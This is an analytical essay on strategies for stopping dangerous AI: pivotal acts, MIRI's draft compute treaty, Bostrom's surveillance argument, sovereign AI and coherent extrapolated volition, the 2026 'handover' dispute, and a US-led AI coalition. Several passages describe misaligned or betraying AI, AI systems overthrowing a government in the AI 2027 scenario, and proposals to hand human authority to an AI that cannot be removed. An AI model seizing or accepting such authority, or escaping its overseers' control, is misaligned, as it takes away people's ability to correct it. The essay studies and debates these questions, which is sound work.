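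Some proposed acts would buy time by making researchers think faster. Arbital describes an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. In a reply to AI researcher Andrew Critch's post *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI offered a version of this as a less destructive alternative to melting GPUs. At that speed, a six-month lead would give each researcher 5,000 years to think. This would largely solve the leader's problem of having too few months for work that moves at human speed, and it would do so without attacking anyone. However, the researchers might still fail to solve alignment, and until they succeeded, their rivals would be free to carry on. The plan also requires an AI that understands the brain far better than neuroscientists do, which brings back the weak-act dilemma.

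All of this assumes that the leader must keep rivals stopped for a long time, and some people who take AI risk seriously dispute that. On their view, the leader needs a lasting ban only if alignment stays unsolved. A leader whose AI was aligned well enough to do research and run factories could let it build up industry in space, take resources that nobody owns, and put up defences against engineered diseases, cyberattacks and missiles. The leader would then only have to stay ahead, because any misaligned AI that appeared later would face an opponent with vastly more resources.

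This is a good objection to the claim that every leader must ban its rivals' AI, but it is less reassuring as a plan. Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up, because some new technologies, including biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to guard against. The public might also refuse to let a company's AI grow to that size, and an aligned AI would have to respect the refusal. An actor whose industry is far larger than everyone else's also has a decisive strategic advantage, even if it forbids nothing.

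### Critch's case against planning one

Critch set out the best-known case against pivotal acts in two posts in 2022. The first, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, describes how planning to shut down all other AI projects by force affects an organisation long before it can do so.

Such an organisation has to hire people who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions will not want to work with it. As the team grows, its members will start to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If they get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can stop them. Some members will leave and talk, so other labs will learn that this one is prepared to destroy their property. Those labs will become frightened and race harder, with less care for safety. If Critch is right, the hope of becoming a benevolent leader makes the race more dangerous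 even if nobody wins it.

Critch accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. He denied that the first lab to succeed must therefore disable the others. In his view, a lab will probably develop AI with surprising abilities before it reaches AGI, and it can show these abilities to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. Those outsiders can then help to regulate AI. He favoured developing tools to shut down hardware in an emergency, but objected to AI labs building and controlling them.

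One reader was unconvinced by the appeal to outsiders. He pointed out that governments had not banned research that makes viruses more infectious, even though scientists had shown the world how dangerous it can be and had proposed plenty of rules. He argued that AI has far more money behind it and that its dangers are harder to see. He later wrote, under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, that the following year had counted somewhat against his pessimism, since governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development. He also complained that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the odds of getting all the major governments to act together. The complaint is fair, because a harmful plan can still be the best one available, and Critch shows only that planning a pivotal act does harm.

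The writer Scott Alexander suggested, as a compromise, that nobody should found a company to commit a pivotal act, but that a good person who finds themselves able to commit one should do it. By that point they would know that regulation had failed to stop them and would probably fail to stop the next project. This avoids some of the harm that Critch describes, since nobody builds a team around the plan. But it would not reassure rival labs much, because the norm is public and each lab would have to wonder whether its competitors considered themselves good.

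In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch argued that many actors, each contributing a part, could still bring about the change the world needs. His example was an "AI immune system", in which computer networks become far more secure and a network of devices can disable any hardware that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one lab imposed it on the world, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed some of it. He thought the process would be safer because it would happen piece by piece, and easier because people would not be alarmed that one group was trying to change the whole world.

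Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded gentle only because it was vague. Someone would have to monitor every computer in the world, and someone would have to decide what happened to countries that refused. He said he had chosen his own example "to be frank about these things being scary". The reply is strong but awkward coming from him, because he will not name the act he prefers, so nobody can judge whether it is less frightening than Critch's network.

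Other readers pointed out how hard it would be for the network to detect rogue AI reliably. Crude detectors would shut down harmless computers if they were too sensitive and could miss a rogue AI if they weren't sensitive enough. Accurate detectors would need constant updates as AI changed, and a hostile AI could attack the people who supply the updates.

Bensinger replied that people should look for the best plan without deciding in advance that it must involve many actors. A plan with more steps and more participants is harder to check for flaws, and a cautious project slowed by committees might lose to a careless one. He said that a project that never attempts anything drastic is safer in the sense that it is less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, but a catastrophe may still follow if nobody else prevents it.

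A critic responding to *Pivotal acts means something specific* also objected to the concept itself, saying that it draws a false line between acts that save the world and acts that merely help. The critic thought the concept pushes people towards heroics, which seldom make complex systems safer, and that many small improvements might together do what no single act could. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that small improvements do not stop the last careless lab.

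### MIRI's turn to a treaty

MIRI itself has since moved away from the idea of a lab saving the world with its own AI. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that until recently it had put much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of dangerous AI. It changed its mind because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public and policymakers had responded to its warnings better than it expected. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. If governments would not agree to that, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. It thought this plan was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to succeed than any other.

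*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty from MIRI's technical governance team. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains its main terms. The United States and China would lead, and other countries would join later. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, which is less than a tenth of what was used to train GPT-4, a model already on sale in 2023. Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

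The two limits work together. At 40% of their peak speed, a common level of efficiency, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a cheat with a small hidden cluster would make little progress. Better algorithms would weaken this protection by making smaller runs more dangerous. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

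The treaty is based on the assumption that people can stop dangerous AI without help from a powerful AI, as long as enough governments want to. This contradicts the doubtful premise in Yudkowsky's dilemma. Signatories would still need force. They could impose sanctions on anyone trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, carry out targeted cyber or military attacks on their facilities. A pivotal act was supposed to achieve some of the same things, but under the treaty states would follow published rules, and a council would review any use of force.

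The treaty's weakness is that it needs the continued consent of both leading powers. Either could withdraw with twelve months' notice, although the other parties could use that time to ensure that the withdrawing country did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. Neither government has adopted the treaty, and in October 2026 MIRI was still collecting evidence of China's willingness to negotiate.

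A halt would also need a plan for what comes after it. Barnett and Scher think it might have to last for decades before anyone could safely resume. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would use the time to make people more intelligent, then leave alignment to those people. Enhancing human intelligence was already on Arbital's list of pivotal acts, so on their view the treaty protects the world while somebody prepares a pivotal act. A leading company or state would need much less power to join the treaty than to carry out a pivotal act, but it would need much more restraint because it would have to give up its lead.

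## Would it have to rule the world instead?

If a pivotal act works only with lasting enforcement, a leading actor cannot save the world with one act and then step back. The act might grow into something like a government:

1. The leader shuts down every dangerous AI project, and other people start to rebuild.
2. To catch them, the leader has to watch chip factories, data centres and eventually researchers, in every country.
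3. Some of the rebuilders are governments with armies, so the leader needs enough force to overrule them.
4. Somebody has to decide which AI is too dangerous to allow, and revise the decision as the technology changes. In effect, that person is making law for the world.
5. All this takes very good AI, so the leader exempts itself from its own ban.

The leader does not have to want power for any of this to happen. It only has to want the first step to last.

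How intrusive the monitoring becomes depends largely on progress in algorithms. Suppose that training a catastrophic AI takes 10²⁶ computing operations today. Only a large data centre could do that, and it would be hard to hide. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, can perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year, or 1/500 of the requirement. If better algorithms cut the requirement threefold every year, sixteen chips could complete the training within a year after less than six years of progress. If algorithms improved by only 20% a year, reaching that point would take 34 years. The starting figure and both rates are invented, but the gap between the two results explains why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as hardware, which means policing ideas.

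Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. The website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a draft treaty, and Article IV would let anyone carry out training runs below 10²² operations without approval. Governments would have to halt any run they discovered above the treaty's limits, and exceptions would need a two-thirds vote of an international council. Article IX covers checks on research, and its notes suggest that governments might treat a researcher's deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

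### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known general argument for worldwide enforcement is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom's example is "easy nukes", a scenario in which physicists in the 1930s discover that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would have failed, because other scientists would have made the same discovery. Governments could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, and Bostrom attributes this to luck.

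The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

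- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out gentler remedies. Censorship only delays the danger, and deterrence fails against people who do not mind dying. If a technology made mass destruction easy, halving the number of people who wanted to use it that way might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because a handful of them may be enough. That leaves catching people before they act. Every state would have to do this, since would-be destroyers from anywhere could operate from a state that refused. So the world needs both extremely effective policing within states and strong governance above them.

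In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI scans the recordings for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

Preventing dangerous AI does not require anything like this yet. As long as building it takes a large data centre, few actors can do so, and the main problem is rivalry between them. Bostrom also gives the example of a leading developer that may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody more reckless. Inspectors and a binding agreement could deal with that rivalry. Freedom tags, or something close to them, become relevant only if sixteen chips and a good algorithm are enough to build dangerous AI.

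Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether more surveillance and global governance would be good on balance. He repeats his older warning that a world government would be a single point of failure. But he also points out that his argument does not depend on legitimacy. For the hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He calls a system kept unused until then "turnkey totalitarianism". It would have to exist in advance, because the warning might be as short as hours or days.

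The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more harm than they used to. He adds that policy built around unlikely extremes tends to be bad policy. The demand for data is reasonable, although if the first disaster is large enough, there will be no chance to gather more. His other worry is harder to answer, because a terrible enough possibility can seem to justify almost any power, and a leader looking for a justification will notice this.

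### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Human inspectors could not watch every computer on Earth, so a leader would probably give much of the work to AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as summarized in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 15*, distinguishes several forms such an AI could take. An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out a high-level command and waits for the next one. A *sovereign* needs no commands and may pursue very long-range aims.

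A leader could ask an oracle where the hidden data centres are and send its own people to close them. It could order a genie to close them. Or it could give a sovereign the lasting aim of preventing dangerous AI and let it act on its own.

Bostrom thinks the distinction between a genie and a sovereign is a fine one, and enforcement shows why. A genie ordered to destroy certain chips could finish the job, but one ordered to keep everyone from building dangerous AI would spend decades deciding for itself whom to watch and when to use force. It would effectively be a sovereign, except that its owner could call it off.

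Bostrom warns that it is not obvious how to rank the three by safety, although an oracle sounds safest. An oracle that works perfectly will also answer a tyrant's questions. Clay Farris Naff, a science writer in the reading group, saw this as a reason to give the AI some autonomy, so that it could refuse an order to commit genocide.

Human oversight may also protect people less than they expect. A genie could describe its plan before carrying it out, but if it has misunderstood what people value, it will not know which details would horrify them. A short summary of a plan for the whole world also leaves out nearly everything.

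### What a sovereign should aim at

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed an aim for an AI that nobody could correct. An example on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, explains the basic idea. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If you know this and want to help Fred, you give him box B, because he would choose it if he knew what you know.

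The proposal extends this to everyone and everything. The AI would predict what each person would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the person they wish to be. It would then take its goals from the wishes on which these predictions converge.

This approach is attractive because the programmers do not have to make their own values permanent. In a June 2004 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky wrote that this extrapolated humanity might change the procedure, or choose to write something other than a friendly AI. A sovereign built this way could in principle decide to hand power back.

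The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to build an AI that works out what a wiser humanity would want. Yudkowsky thought ordinary programming methods were hopeless for this. Today's language models make the prediction step look less absurd than it did in 2004, but nobody could check the prediction the way Fred can open box B and see that you were right about what he wanted.

People's values may also fail to converge, as LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* points out. Two people who know all the same facts can still disagree about how much liberty to give up for safety. This might not prevent stabilization, because the wish to survive is about as widely shared as any. But an AI acting on that wish would have to decide whose projects to stop and how much privacy to take away, and people would disagree about those choices.

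In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) complained that the theory discounts the politics of the period before such an AI exists. If everyone's wishes count, people have less reason to fight over who builds it, but only if they trust the builders to keep their promise. A company or government that intended to use its own values would make the same promise.

Yudkowsky called the idea obsolete almost as soon as he published it. He thought he had confused a procedure for choosing an AI's goals with a description of a nice place to live. The proposal is still a useful measure of how much a sovereign's makers would have to get right before they gave up control of it.

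### Four ways to stop dangerous AI

The table compares the main options. Its entries are rough judgements, and they assume that each option works as its designers intend.

| | One-off act | Standing ban enforced by AI | Human-led world authority | Sovereign AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment needed** | High, for one task | High, for as long as the ban lasts | Little or none | Highest: the AI's own values must be good |
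| **How long it protects** | Perhaps a few years | As long as the AI and its controllers keep it up | As long as the great powers consent | Indefinitely |
| **Power it takes** | Enough to overcome every state once | Enough to watch and overrule every state continuously | Inspectors, sanctions and the backing of great powers | More than everyone else combined |
| **How easily it is undone** | Easily, by rebuilding | Easily by its controllers, hardly at all by others | Fairly easily, if a great power leaves | Only if the AI allows it |
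| **Who can object** | Nobody beforehand, everybody afterwards | Its controllers | Member governments and, in democracies, their voters | Anyone, but the AI decides whether it matters |

The human-led authority is the only option that avoids the weak-act dilemma, because it doesn't require anyone to solve alignment first. It is also the easiest option to object to and, for the same reason, one of the easiest to break, while the options that last longest give outsiders the least say.

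### Where the slide could stop

For a stopping point to be stable, rivals must not be able to escape the ban, and the enforcers must not be able to extend it to whatever else they dislike. Strengthening the enforcers makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder.

One answer is to keep the mandate narrow. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to prevent devastation and to suppress things that nearly everyone opposes. An authority with that mandate could leave taxes, schools and religion alone. This is less reassuring when the danger is AI, because plenty of people want to build more powerful AI, and a ban would not have the near-universal support that a ban on home-made nuclear bombs would. Also, if AI comes to run most of the economy, whoever decides which AI is permitted will influence nearly everything.

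Another answer is to divide control of the enforcement system. Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system might need permission from several independent parties to operate, and that each official might see only the information needed for a particular decision. He knows of no fundamental barrier to this, but he does not claim that it is likely to be achieved. It would also be hard to make a leader who already controls the system alone accept such limits.

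A third possibility is a ban that ends once alignment is solved. Somebody would have to certify the solution, and the natural candidates are the enforcers, who would lose their jobs by doing so. Superintelligence would follow the end of the ban, and the question of who controls it would come up again.

Mowshowitz (2026) is more pessimistic in *Being Against Handoverism*. He writes that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he knows of to letting AI take charge is at least as bad or would not last. On this view, anyone who builds superintelligence will end up with an AI sovereign or something worse.

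But not building it is stable only while a ban can be enforced, and the calculation with sixteen chips suggests that enforcement depends on slow progress in algorithms. The most plausible stopping point is therefore a human authority over chips and large data centres while dangerous AI still needs both. It would govern only one part of life and might last for decades, though not for ever. The great powers would have to set it up before better algorithms made it useless.

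### A scenario in which the leader wins

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed fictional forecast that includes a scenario where a leader succeeds. A company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The "slowdown" ending is the more hopeful of the story's two endings.

In that ending, OpenBrain finds that its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned, and shuts it down. The American government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its domestic rivals, so it can slow down without losing the lead. OpenBrain then builds a series of models whose reasoning people can read, and reaches aligned superintelligence. China's most powerful AI turns out to be misaligned and willing to betray its makers. The two countries sign a treaty, but around 2030 AI systems on both sides help overthrow the Chinese Communist Party. Countries then join a federal world government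 under the name of the United Nations.

That government nominally holds power at the end, but the United States controls it, and the superintelligence behind American power answers to a small committee of government officials and OpenBrain executives. People are rich and safe and have elections, but they depend on the committee's continuing good behaviour. So the hopeful ending moves from a decision to pause one model to something close to world rule in about three years, without anyone setting out to conquer the world.

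Kokotajlo and colleagues stress that the scenario is a forecast and not a recommendation. It also gives OpenBrain a comfortable lead. A variant, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), starts with two strong rivals only one month behind OpenBrain, because the real race at the start of 2026 looked closer than the fictional one. With so short a lead, OpenBrain could hardly replace its best model without falling behind.

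When members of the same group did make a recommendation, in July 2026, they called instead for a slower approach to superintelligence. Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted the transition to take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year. Their scenario, *AI 2040*, centres on an agreement between the United States and China, with a pause around 2035, according to the investor and commentator Michael Parekh in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Decides?* (2026).

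### The handover dispute of November 2026

Whether people should ever let superintelligent AI make their decisions was a question for philosophers and bloggers until November 25, 2026, when a report by Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, made it a public dispute between AI companies. Citing people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, Mills wrote that some employees there had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems.

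The argument for handing decisions to AI starts with cases like self-driving cars. Once the evidence shows that a machine drives more safely than people, insisting on human drivers means more people die. The same reasoning applies if AI also becomes better at curing diseases and preventing disasters. Mills quoted Amodei as saying that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But he had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Mills also cited an Anthropic slide from several years ago, disclosed in a lawsuit, that described an imagined "utopia ruled by god in a box".

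Rival executives disagreed. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*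 (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report, and Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei's distinction covers most of the remarks that Mills quoted, since driving a car is a task. It is less useful for stabilization, because "find and stop every dangerous training run" sounds like a task even though an AI that did this worldwide would be overruling governments. Amodei also wrote that society should never sacrifice self-determination "at the altar of efficiency or security". Taken literally, this rules out forcing a ban on the world even to prevent a catastrophe, though it allows a ban that people choose democratically.

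Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. He cited an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports one.

"Handover" covers very different arrangements. Parekh lists several that Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, has discussed. In one, an aligned AI wins an election and becomes "President Claude". In another, a "Parliament of Angels", each person has an AI representative that votes as that person would after thousands of hours of study. This resembles coherent extrapolated volition, except that it counts people's improved opinions as votes and doesn't need them to converge. In the most extreme, people ask a godlike and benevolent AI to arrange the universe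 as it sees fit. If President Claude still held elections, voters could remove it at the next one, but nobody could remove the godlike AI.

In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) objects even to kindly AI rule, in which AI does everything essential and people live on the proceeds under its loving, paternal care. Parekh has a more immediate worry. He thinks that for at least the next decade, control is more likely to pass to a few people in AI companies and governments than to any AI.

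## Could a coalition of democracies use an AI lead to secure a stable world?

A coalition of elected governments sounds like a less alarming leader than a company or a sovereign AI, because voters could replace the people in charge. In 2024 and early 2025, several influential people in American AI argued that such a coalition should get clearly ahead of China and use its lead to make the world safe. Amodei's entente strategy is the best-known version. By late 2026 he still wanted the coalition to lead, but he also wanted AI companies to slow down and the United States to negotiate with China.

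### The original case

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner hopes that the United States and its allies will be about two years ahead of China when superintelligence arrives. They could then use part of the lead to make sure their AI was safe, for example by delaying for six months. Once it was clear they would win, they would offer China a deal. China would accept limits on dangerous AI, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology and had American military power behind it.

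Altman also called for a US-led coalition in a *Washington Post* op-ed the following month. His version was more commercial. He wanted better security at AI companies, more data centres and power plants, and a policy on exporting AI, as well as new international norms.

Amodei described the entente in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), a reply by the physicist Max Tegmark published the same month, quotes the main passage and notes that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, also uses the word. In Amodei's plan, the democracies secure their own supply of chips, scale up quickly, and keep chips from their adversaries. They use military superiority as a threat, and offer a share of AI's benefits to every country that supports their strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries join, the holdouts become isolated, until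 they would rather "give up competing with democracies" than face a stronger opponent. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Aschenbrenner proposes that the coalition wait until it has nearly won the AI race, then offer China a deal that leaves the Chinese Communist Party in power at home. Amodei wants the coalition to start recruiting other countries at once and to spread democracy. A Chinese leader could accept Aschenbrenner's deal and keep his job, but might reasonably see Amodei's as a slow attempt to remove him.

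GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* reports that a commission that advises Congress on China called in November 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. In January 2025, President Trump made it official policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." Neither statement included a plan for using an AI lead. That month, in the Wall Street Journal op-ed *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), Amodei and the former White House official Matt Pottinger urged Trump to establish a "historic advantage" for the free world.

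Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released models close to the best American ones. Amodei told ChinaTalk, an interview series, that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones near the frontier. In his essay on DeepSeek, he argued that its progress made export controls on chips more important. If China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models for a while. Because AI helps build better AI, these countries might turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

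The case has five premises:

1. Democracies can get a clear lead in AI and keep it.
2. The lead makes them secure.
3. Their rivals eventually join them or give way.
4. The coalition stays democratic.
5. It keeps control of its AI.

### A lead that lasts

Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Dan Wang estimates that the present lead is six to nine months. Anthropic thinks the gap is this small because Chinese companies get around American restrictions.

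The first is to use American chips that they cannot legally buy. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies can also train their models in data centres in Southeast Asia, because American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use. The second is *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of collecting those outputs through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

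Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells models that its Chinese competitors want to copy. But Kyle Chan, testifying to Congress in April 2026, also described Chinese labs, particularly start-ups, as short of computing power.

Aschenbrenner was less confident in 2024 that the lead would last. In a decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total, so he thought it might build the largest data centres faster. It could also steal American algorithms. He thought a spy could pass on the most important ones in an hour-long call, which export controls on chips would not prevent.

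Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, doubts that an AI lead is a single thing. In *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he imagines that America has the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, such as by letting one country launch cyberattacks that the other cannot detect or recover from.

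Anthropic accepts part of this. It describes four fronts in the competition: how capable a country's models are, how widely the country uses them, how many other countries buy them, and whether its politics stay stable. It considers the first the most important, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. It also dislikes the word "race", because there is no point at which one side has won for good. This is probably right, but it makes the first premise harder to meet, because the coalition has to stay ahead for as long as it wants to be secure.

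### From a lead to security

Aschenbrenner's main evidence for the second premise is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. But the coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

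If a century of progress takes exactly ten years, each year of lead equals ten years of ordinary progress. The table applies this rate, then subtracts the six-month safety delay that Aschenbrenner wants the lead to allow.

| Lead over rivals | Worth in ordinary military progress | Worth after a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.7 years | Nothing: the rival is ahead |
| 9 months | 7.5 years | 2.5 years |
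| 12 months | 10 years | 5 years |
| 24 months | 20 years | 15 years |
| 30 months | 25 years | 20 years |

A nine-month lead, the top of Wang's range, would give the democracies a much smaller advantage than the Gulf War coalition had over Iraq. A two-year lead would just reach the bottom of the Gulf War range, but the democracies would need two and a half years if they spent six months of their lead on safety. If AI compressed the century into five years instead of ten, each lead would give twice the advantage, and two years would be more than enough.

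In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Bauschard, like other sceptics, replies that a better model does not by itself produce factories or drones.

Military superiority also guarantees less than these comparisons suggest. The victors of 1991 freed Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. The United States had an economy about a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's and still withdrew in 2021, because the war was not worth an unlimited effort to American voters. "Eternal 1991" is an awkward slogan because American dominance did not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998, against the wishes of a United States that had no serious rival. Similar dominance would not keep the world safe from dangerous AI if a single determined country could build it.

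Defenders can instead make the more modest claim that democracies must not fall behind. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), argues that a country could defend itself against powerful AI only with comparably powerful AI. He doesn't want to rely on nuclear deterrence, because AI might find submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. A country might also use AI surveillance and propaganda to take over others, with no clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. Bauschard agrees that democracies need enough capability to deter an attack. But stabilization requires making China stop building dangerous AI, and a coalition strong enough to protect itself from China may still be unable to do that.

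### Why rivals would join

*Policy on the AI Exponential* contains Amodei's most detailed offer to other countries. Members of the coalition would share chips and the machines that make them, help defend one another, and coordinate their safety rules so that companies did not face different rules in each country. They might also approve AI-designed drugs together. In return, they would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. The coalition would start with democracies and later admit other countries willing to meet its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. Every member would keep full authority over its own affairs.

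This could appeal to many countries that have little chance of building frontier AI themselves. China would be harder to persuade, because the Communist Party would have to give up methods of control it already uses to stay in power. If some regimes stayed outside, Amodei says, the coalition would be well placed to "contain and outcompete" them.

Aschenbrenner's offer asks China for less, but China would have to trust it. A promise not to interfere is worth little if the country making it will soon be able to break it without risk. *The Adolescence of Technology* would not reassure Beijing either. In it, Amodei supports helping democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also describes, without quite adopting it, the view that autocracy will be unacceptable as a form of government once powerful AI exists. Bauschard points out that a growing American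 lead could make China think it is running out of time to act, and so give it a reason to act soon.

Defenders of seeking a lead think a tight race would be worse. Anthropic expects that in a tight race, governments would be afraid to regulate and companies would release models too early, and it argues that talks with China will go best when America is well ahead. Aschenbrenner adds that an agreement between equals would be unstable. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could reduce their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few more would have gained almost nothing. With AI, a side that cheated might gain a decisive advantage from a few months of secret work.

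This is a serious problem for any treaty, but a large American lead does not solve it. China would still be tempted to cheat, especially if it disliked the terms. The lead helps only if the coalition can detect the cheating and stop it in time.

### Whether the coalition would stay democratic

Aschenbrenner gives an unusual reason for wanting democracies to win. He writes that he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and he wants free societies to be able to keep experimenting, arguing and correcting their mistakes. This is a better argument than asserting that Western values are best, but it also counts against giving any government, including his own, overwhelming power. He admits that the temptation to use such power would be terrible.

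In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second among the actors he fears most, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies. Autocrats have always needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. AI could remove that check, in democracies as well, by letting a handful of people operate an army of drones. Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would forbid domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. In June he added that courts and legislatures should oversee autonomous weapons, and that governments should never use fully autonomous weapons against their own people.

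A reviewer in Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, still finds this a shockingly simple picture of good democracies and bad autocracies. The reviewer points out that Amodei is arming a military under a president who "just invaded one sovereign country". The forum post *China won't win the AI race* raises the related concern that AI could help entrench power in the United States as well as in China.

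These objections expose a gap in the plan, though they do not show that an American-led order would be as bad as a Chinese-led one. Amodei's coalition can set conditions for countries that want to join, but it would struggle to enforce them against the United States, which has the leading companies and most of the computing power. Its allies have some leverage because the best chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, but a small ally that relied on America for its defence would hesitate to use it.

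### Whether anyone would control the AI

Tegmark's objection applies however democratic the coalition is. He thinks people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He expects that if the West races, China will too, both will neglect safety, and whichever side builds AGI first will lose control of it. He calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an arms race, both sides lose as soon as either one finishes.

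This disagreement about control also explains why he and Aschenbrenner disagree about treaties. A country that secretly breaks a treaty may come to dominate the world if it can control its AI. If nobody can control superintelligence, breaking the treaty would destroy that country along with everyone else, so it has no motive to cheat. An agreement may therefore depend less on trust between the United States and China than on whether both believe that superintelligence would escape their control.

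Tegmark's alternative is to go "full steam ahead" with *tool AI*, meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for its own AI companies out of self-interest, as it does for aircraft and medicines. AGI developers would have to quantify the risk, as jet engine makers do, and could deploy their systems only once the estimate was low enough. The United States and China would then have a reason to coordinate their standards and jointly pressure other countries to adopt them. His plan also ends with powerful states imposing rules on weaker ones, but the two main rivals would do it together.

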